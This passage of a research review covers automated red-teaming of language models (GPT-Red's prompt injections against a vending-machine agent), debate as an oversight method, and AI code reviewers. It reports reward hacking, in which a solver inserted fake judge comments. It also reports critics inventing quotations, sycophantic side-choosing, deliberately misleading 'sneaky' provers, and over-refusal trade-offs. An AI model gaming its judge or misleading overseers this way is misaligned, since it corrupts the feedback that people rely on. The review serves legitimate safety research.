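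OpenAI also used GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. A single case can't show how often attacks that work in a simulation will work on the real system.

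OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than human testers in every respect, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks that unfold over several messages, and jailbreaks.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models harder to attack, and it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

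The researchers measured how often each attack in one set succeeded against an earlier defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software largely by itself. The table shows the results of these and other tests. A direct prompt injection is a message to the model meant to override higher-priority instructions, while an indirect one appears in something the model reads, such as a web page.

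| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, task sets and an area of work kept out of training | It resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New indirect attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| The human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |

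The results range from about one success in 2,000 to nearly one in two, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. The first row includes attacks that OpenAI chose for their strength, which makes the low scores less surprising. OpenAI adds that errors and ambiguities in the tests can prevent any model from reaching 100%. The second row may overstate the risk in real use, because the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

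GPT-5.6 had the best results, but it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its success against GPT-Red may partly come from having seen similar attacks. The human attacks are a more independent check, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt them to it. OpenAI argues that models can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

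Some of the improvement also predates GPT-Red. An early version discovered a class of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used a series of earlier attackers to train the models in between. The paper gives GPT-5.2 as the first release to benefit, but the accompanying post gives GPT-5.3. OpenAI's earlier *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent.

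Successive GPT models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of better attackers. The smaller self-play experiments are stronger evidence of that effect because they compared defenders trained against different attackers. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities did not suffer, and that it was not simply refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI made all of these measurements on its own models.

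### Attackers for goals they have not seen

Training a separate attacker for every possible failure would be slow, particularly as models gain new abilities. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested whether a small attacker could learn to pursue goals absent from its training. They used Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters.

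The attacker receives a goal in ordinary language, along with a specific example and a suggested approach from a much larger model. The larger model also writes a marking guide for the goal. After the target replies, a judge model uses the guide to decide whether the attack succeeded. A successful attack scores 1, a failed one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −0.2.

Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goals used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on new kinds. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new kinds.

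The size of that gap is uncertain, because the researchers measured success differently in the two cases. A judge model scored attacks on the familiar goals, while fixed detectors from garak, an open-source security-testing tool, scored attacks on the unfamiliar ones. For some unfamiliar goals, the larger model had changed the description so much that it no longer matched what the detector checked for, so no attack could succeed, whether or not the attacker had been trained.

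Padmakumar and colleagues also found that training did not make successful attacks more diverse. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average. Rewarding diversity sometimes improved both diversity and success on new goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft obtained much better results in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), with the more familiar goal of eliciting harmful content. Their method, AdvGRPO, lets the attacker send up to five messages and adapt each one to the target's previous reply. One reward measures how far the target's reply meets the harmful goal. Another measures whether the attacker's messages are coherent and stay on that goal, which helps the attacker learn even when most of its attacks fail.

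Their best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded on 91.0% of the goals in HarmBench, which it had not trained on, up from 60.0% before training. Against three models it had never faced, it succeeded on 82.0–88.5% of those goals. The goals are of the same broad kind as those in training, so the result doesn't contradict the weaker transfer that Padmakumar and colleagues found between quite different goals.

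Removing a model's refusals made it willing to help with attacks, but that was not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after other training had stopped it from refusing harmful requests. It succeeded on 55.0% of the HarmBench goals, slightly fewer than the ordinary model did with suitable instructions. Other models without refusals did worse.

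Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained attackers and defenders together. They compared their defenders with those from Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, another method that trains the two roles as separate models. All the defenders started as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two columns show how often attacks succeeded, so lower is better. The last two show how often the defender answered harmless requests that looked suspicious, so higher is better.

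| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks | "Do Anything Now" attacks | Harmless requests in XSTest | Harmless requests in WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, smaller attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

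No method was best on every measure. AdvGame resisted the most attacks but refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. AdvGRPO's defender became more robust when it trained against the larger attacker, but also refused more harmless requests.

The attacker's initial strength also mattered. When both models began without any practice, the defender was soon stopping almost every attack, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. That leaves both models little to learn from, so Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before introducing a defender that was also learning.

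AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though the defender was also learning. The researchers suggested this was one reason their defender did worse against the "Do Anything Now" attacks, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. They tried two techniques that encourage a model to vary its wording. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to adjust, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy, so Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed rewarding new strategies instead, as Beutel and colleagues had tried to do, or training against a varied group of defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

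## Does training models to argue against each other help a judge find the truth?

A debater earns its reward when a judge sides with it, whether or not it is right. OpenAI could often check automatically whether an attack had succeeded, but a judge's decision is an opinion. Training models to debate can therefore help a judge find the truth only if debaters win more easily with true positions than with false ones.

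### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum contest in which two models take turns making short statements to a human judge. Each model first answers the question, and the two answers may be the same. The statements that follow are mainly for training, after which a model can answer without debating.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to show whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

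"AI Safety via Debate" gives the everyday example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument without listing everything that matters about the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because she would have given up on Alaska.

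A short debate can settle a question whose full answer is very long. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob points to the second half, which contains only two. Alice splits that half into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to the last four numbers. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that a number such as 15 is prime, which the judge can check by division. This process takes four splits for sixteen numbers and about twenty for a million.

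Irving and colleagues compared debate with the theory of computation. A judge who can make only quick checks can confirm an answer without debaters if it comes with a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a much larger class of problems, including who wins a board game of limited length. They called this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes. In their one experiment, an automated judge had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. When competing agents chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

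### Training a debater by self-play

The first promising results with language models came from debaters without special training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the judge could not read, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found much the same for reading questions, but not for other kinds of task. Anthropic had tried training debaters in 2023, but the judge's accuracy did not improve significantly.

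*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate. The models debated hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both gave their opening arguments at the same time, then each replied once. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. It chose an answer and gave its confidence.

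The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is a simple stand-in for RLHF, where a person rates a persuasive answer that nobody has argued against.

The debater was a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained by self-play, as some attackers and defenders do:

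1. The model debates a copy of itself.
2. Whenever it is the chosen side's turn, that side writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each. With two turns, this produces four endings.
3. The judge's confidence in that side is the reward for each ending. A speech's reward is the average over the endings that follow from it.
4. The model trains on each pair of speeches, becoming more likely to write the better one.

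The last step uses the Bradley-Terry formula to decide how strongly to prefer one speech to the other:

target preference = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and Arnesen and colleagues set γ to 7 for debate. Suppose one opening speech leads to two endings, with the judge's confidence at 80% and 60%, and another leads to endings at 50% and 30%. The rewards are the averages, 0.7 and 0.4, regardless of which answer is right, so the model learns to prefer the first speech about 89% of the time.

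By the end of training, the debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate when it heard the trained debater argue against itself than when it heard the untrained debater do so. Training consultants made them more persuasive too, but did not make the judge that heard them more accurate.

The researchers also tried two stronger forms of consultancy to find out what makes debate work. The table gives average accuracy during training.

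| Method | What the judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from the judge seeing both sides. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation, which is central to the original proposal, affected the judge's decisions.

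Training against an opponent may still have improved what the models learned. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as it had before, whereas the consultant appeared to quote less and mostly repeated itself. The debater's gains also carried over to a judge it had not trained with, while the consultant's carried over only partly. Empty claims are probably less effective when the judge can compare them with a better-supported argument.

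### Human judges with strong opinions

The judge in those experiments could not have known the answers in advance. People usually already have opinions on a disputed question, and a debate has to change their minds when they are wrong without misleading them when they are right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims about the disease were true, then judged them again after three rounds of debate or consultancy. The claims were hard to assess. One concerned whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, given instructions but no special training, played the debaters and consultants. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

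| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Each overall figure comes from 448 sessions. Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy was large for the mainstream group, but for sceptics it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

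The main danger of consultancy was that a persuasive consultant would argue for the wrong answer. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

These people judged only COVID-19 claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. After debate on the COVID-19 claims, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the human judges.

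A larger study again found that debate helped people, but it cast doubt on whether debate helps AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, again without special training.

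People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The debate group had only 92 people, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after. It also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room to improve. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers after debate and gave confident people more weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

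The researchers also asked some people about a different statement on the same topic as the debate, to see whether a corrected belief would carry over to it. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

### Why AI judges gain less

AI judges matter because training can require far more decisions than people could make. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the effect of debate varied greatly from one AI judge to another. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

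The better models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as in the experiments with hidden stories. The debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was also only slightly more capable than some of the judges.

When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of one model, discussed a debate, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a second opinion is worth less when it comes from a similar model.

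Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict when debate would help. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic then argued that the solution was right or wrong. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

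The measure of success was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 15.7 |
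| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. This pattern is plausible but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairs. The first result also fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions, so the wording of the instructions matters too.

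Where debate helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. That is valuable in training because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to repeat it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later replies made no measurable difference, so a single critique was nearly as good as a full debate and took less computation. But Elasky and colleagues tested only the judge's decisions and did not use them to train any model.

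### Using debate to train the model that answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train a model on such decisions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. Its weakness is reward hacking, in which a model trained for long enough learns which mistakes its judge overlooks and can then raise its score without doing the task any better.

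The Google DeepMind researchers used maths problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of training to see what a fallible judge would produce. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic.

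Without a critic, the solver soon learned to trick the judge. It inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or from an opponent. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

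Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with the critic it then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without one. The two-point difference is small, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate its certainty. Staying near the peak matters more, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

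The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Kenton and colleagues tried different instructions and got the same behaviour.

In early trials the critic also wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers fixed this with a 150-word limit, enforced by a penalty. They think debate training will probably teach the players to trick the judge unless something restrains them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

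The critic behaved worse with a less capable judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its explanation to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weaker judge more reliable, and nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without a reply, although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

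In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the known answers. One learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Another was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict and improved only slowly. Spotting a mistake was evidently easier than getting this judge to accept it.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs to learn alongside the solver. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, found no measurable benefit from improving the critic as well as the solver. It imitated training by generating several drafts and keeping the one the judge preferred, which may explain the difference. Like the DeepMind study, it found that extra rounds of debate could make the judge harder to exploit.

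### Is a lie harder to defend?

All these experiments treat the debater on the wrong side as lying. But a model that defends a false claim may believe it, and so argue as well as a model defending the truth. The earlier paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore used moral and political questions without agreed answers, and established what each model thought before the debates.

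The researchers asked four models each question five times, then reworded it and asked again. They treated a consistent answer as a belief and discarded questions where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the idea that lying is a disadvantage. Yet when another model compared arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own belief as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Debaters may have been more persuasive when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge shared those beliefs, since AI models learn from similar text.

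Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge's opinions opposed its own beliefs, then let it choose which side to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side, a form of sycophancy that debate is supposed to discourage. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, which is why many experiments have both sides write at once.

### Faults that neither debater can find

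In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he can tell which half of the range contains the false count. Beth Barnes (2020) described a case where this fails, which she called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows the claim is false. But the judge understands only division. Alice splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten statements is false, and Bob doesn't know which.

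If Bob can only guess, his chance of choosing the right range is about one in ten. Alice then splits the chosen range into ten again. After three rounds, the chance that Bob's range still contains the factor is about one in a thousand. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. In the end, Bob points to a number that doesn't divide the original number, and the judge sides with Alice.

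The judge could reject any argument that is too long to check, but then Alice would also lose when the number really was prime. Whether or not the number is prime, the judge hears Bob insist that there is a mistake and fail to find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one the judge can decide.

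In the example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Nine of these estimates are too low and one is much too high, but Alice can't tell which one is too high. It is as if she had to bet at Bob's odds. A bet that a particular range is empty would win a small amount nine times out of ten and lose nine times as much on the tenth. Alice would gain nothing on average, so Bob can defend his honest uncertainty without finding the factor.

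The method guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Many arguments are unstable. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right when each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only about 37% likely when each step is 99% likely. An estimator can't reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99%, so the method assumes that a true claim also has a more stable argument in its favour. This is a demanding assumption because long proofs and large programs often depend on every step.

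Early experimental evidence is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to debate on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory, they still describe their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Learning from convincing wrong answers

Another approach trains the judge as well. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used school maths problems with known answers and gave models three roles:

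- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
- A "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the provers had to adapt to it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to follow, and people with little time judged them more accurately. The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produced a model that was good at misleading people.

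The sneaky prover resembles the attackers that developers use to strengthen a defender. Unlike debaters, the two provers never respond to each other, and training the verifier requires knowing the right answers. Elasky and colleagues point out that the training aims to make reasoning easier to check, not to make conclusions true.

### What a debater learns that a critic does not

CriticGPT wrote critiques with no opponent to answer them, and people who usually knew about the planted bug rated them. A debater has to persuade a judge who may not know the answer, against an opponent that is also improving. Training by debate can teach a model to support its claims with evidence, as Arnesen and colleagues found. It can also teach the opposing model to write solutions that survive criticism, which was not a goal of CriticGPT's training.

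The same pressure makes a debater an unreliable critic. Contractors were supposed to mark CriticGPT down for nitpicks and invented problems. The DeepMind critic lost reward for raising them only when the judge was unconvinced, and it gained none by admitting that a solution was correct. Someone who wanted a list of real faults would still have to check each objection.

Arnesen et al. and Kenton et al. trained their debaters for research, and neither team reports a product that uses one. Debate is more likely to reach users indirectly, when developers use it to train ordinary assistants. Arcadia Alignment thinks AI companies are increasingly likely to train models this way, and worries that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check.

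The method also needs more computing resources. In the DeepMind experiment, the solver took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because only half of the training went towards writing solutions. Using separate models for the solver and the critic would stop the two roles from interfering with each other, but would need twice the memory.

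## Which fault-finding models have reached users, and what had to change first?

Fault-finding models have reached users mainly as code reviewers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products, debaters are still research tools, and the critics that anyone can download need a developer to build a product around them. A code reviewer fits into a routine programmers already have. On GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code, a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request". Colleagues comment on it before it becomes part of the project, and an AI reviewer adds its own comments.

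OpenAI has published the fullest account of how it built a fault-finding model for users. It tested the Codex reviewer within the team that made it, then across the company, before releasing it to the public. CriticGPT, an earlier model, influenced the reviewer's methods but was not suited to everyday use.

### What OpenAI added

Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review a change, but it misses many faults. For example, if a function that used to return an empty list now returns nothing, the changed lines may look harmless, but code in another file that loops over the result will crash.

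The Codex reviewer can search all of the project's files and run code, so it can look up where else the project uses the function and test a suspicion before commenting. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the general model GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

Training specifically for code review improved the results further. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to review code as a separate task from writing it. In a comparison on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5, given only the diff, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. This comparison relies on judgements that the engineers hired by OpenAI found hard to make.

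Written instructions control how much the reviewer reports, from only the most certain and serious bugs to everything it can find. A project can put its own guidelines in an `AGENTS.md` file. With CriticGPT, researchers had controlled this with a bonus for longer critiques.

### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in return for fewer false alarms. They argued that people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They wanted comments with the highest value of

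P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the chance that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage that a wrong comment does.

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes of work, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. On a cautious setting, the reviewer makes 10 comments, and 80% are correct. Each comment saves the team an average of 0.8 × 60 − 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 29 minutes. On a broad setting, it makes 40 comments on the same code, and 30% are correct. Each comment now loses the team 11 minutes on average, because 0.3 × 60 − 15 − 0.7 × 20 = −11.

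| Setting | Real bugs reported | False alarms | Total value if a bug costs 60 minutes | Total value if a bug costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 2 | +290 minutes | +4,610 minutes |
| Broad | 12 | 28 | −440 minutes | +6,040 minutes |

The broad setting finds 50% more bugs, but the team would be better off using it only when each bug takes ten hours to fix, not when bugs are quick to fix. A comment is worth making if its chance of being right is at least 44% when bugs are quick to fix, or about 6% when they take ten hours, which is a good reason to let each project choose its own setting. At the opposite extreme from ten-hour bugs, Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth mentioning even when the reviewer is right.

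The formula assigns the same penalty to every false alarm, but the harm probably grows as false alarms accumulate. A programmer who has dismissed five bad comments may ignore a sixth that is correct. OpenAI presents the formula as a goal and does not explain whether or how it became a training reward.

### Why rare bugs lead to many false alarms

When serious bugs are rare, even a reviewer that seems accurate can be wrong in most of its comments. Suppose 20 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer that catches 80% of these bugs and wrongly comments on 5% of the other 980 changes makes 16 correct comments and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of its comments are false.

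| Reviewer | Changes with a serious bug | Correct comments | False comments | Share of comments that are false | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of bugs, flags 5% of sound changes | 20 of 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 75% | 4 |
| Catches 60% of bugs, flags 1% of sound changes | 20 of 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 45% | 8 |
| Catches 80% of bugs, flags 5% of sound changes | 100 of 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 20 |

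The first and third rows describe the same reviewer, whose comments are much more reliable in the third row only because the code is worse. If programmers or coding models write better code, the reviewer's precision will fall unless it also becomes less likely to flag sound code. Tests in which every program contains a bug, such as those researchers build by planting faults, can't reveal this problem.

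### What the usage figures measure

In October 2025, the Codex reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as all of OpenAI's own. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code.

These figures show that many people use the reviewer and often act on what it reports, but they do not measure its precision. An author may make a harmless change because that is quicker than arguing or because Codex offers to make it, and may leave a real bug for later. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms there, or that people pay less attention to code they did not write.

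The figures also don't measure recall. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of Codex's pull requests, and nobody knows how many of those contained bugs. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, but that counts only people who reacted. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. That is closer to what a user cares about, but they give no number, and the quality of the original code may have changed over the same period.

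### Why the checker used in training needs different settings

OpenAI also uses automated checks as a reward signal when training models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for training and for users, because its mistakes have different consequences in each case.

During training, no person has to read each objection, so false alarms don't waste anyone's time. Approving bad code is more harmful because the model learns to write more of it. OpenAI therefore sets these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible. The checks can also use extra information about the task, such as the requirement for n separate lists in the shared-list example, which would let them reject `[ [] ] * n` immediately.

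A reviewer used by the public may see the same line with no explanation. If the program only counts the inner lists and never changes them, the shared list does no harm. The reviewer has to infer what the programmer wanted, often from incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and each wrong guess wastes someone's time.

Over-sensitive checks also cause problems in training, because a model that learns to satisfy them may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which frustrates users. OpenAI therefore trains the public reviewer as a separate task, while monitoring how well it can grade Codex's own work.

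### Reviewers from other companies

Codex's reviewer has special training, but a developer can also build a reviewer from a general model. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* explains how to do this with GPT-5.5. The developer prompts the model to act as a reviewer, asks for the results in a fixed format, and turns them into comments on the pull request.

Anthropic's product, Code Review, takes the second approach on a larger scale. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) announced it for business customers. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, several Claude agents examine a change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks the suspected problems against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. Customers can add their own rules, such as a limit of five nitpicks per review or a requirement to cite the exact line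 behind any claim about the code's behaviour.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. InfoQ (2026) reported that some commenters doubted whether busy teams could spare the time or money. Anthropic says that the share of its own pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Precision may still be below 99%, because a finding that an engineer ignored would not count as incorrect. The engineers were also judging their own company's product.

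| Reviewer | Specially trained, or a general model with instructions? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | Specially trained |
| A reviewer built from OpenAI's guide | General model with instructions |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Claude agents with instructions |
| Google's Gemini Code Assist | Google does not disclose the model |
| GitHub's Copilot code review | Unclear |
| CodeRabbit | Unclear |

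GitHub has made some of the same changes as OpenAI. Its Copilot reviewer now retrieves context from the whole repository, and *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) promised less noise as a result. GitHub claims in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that Copilot carries out more than one in five code reviews on the site.

CodeRabbit, an independent product, had more than 200,000 installations by March 2026. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model combined with a map of how the code fits together, more than 25 conventional checking tools, and a record of developers' earlier feedback.

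### How many bugs they find

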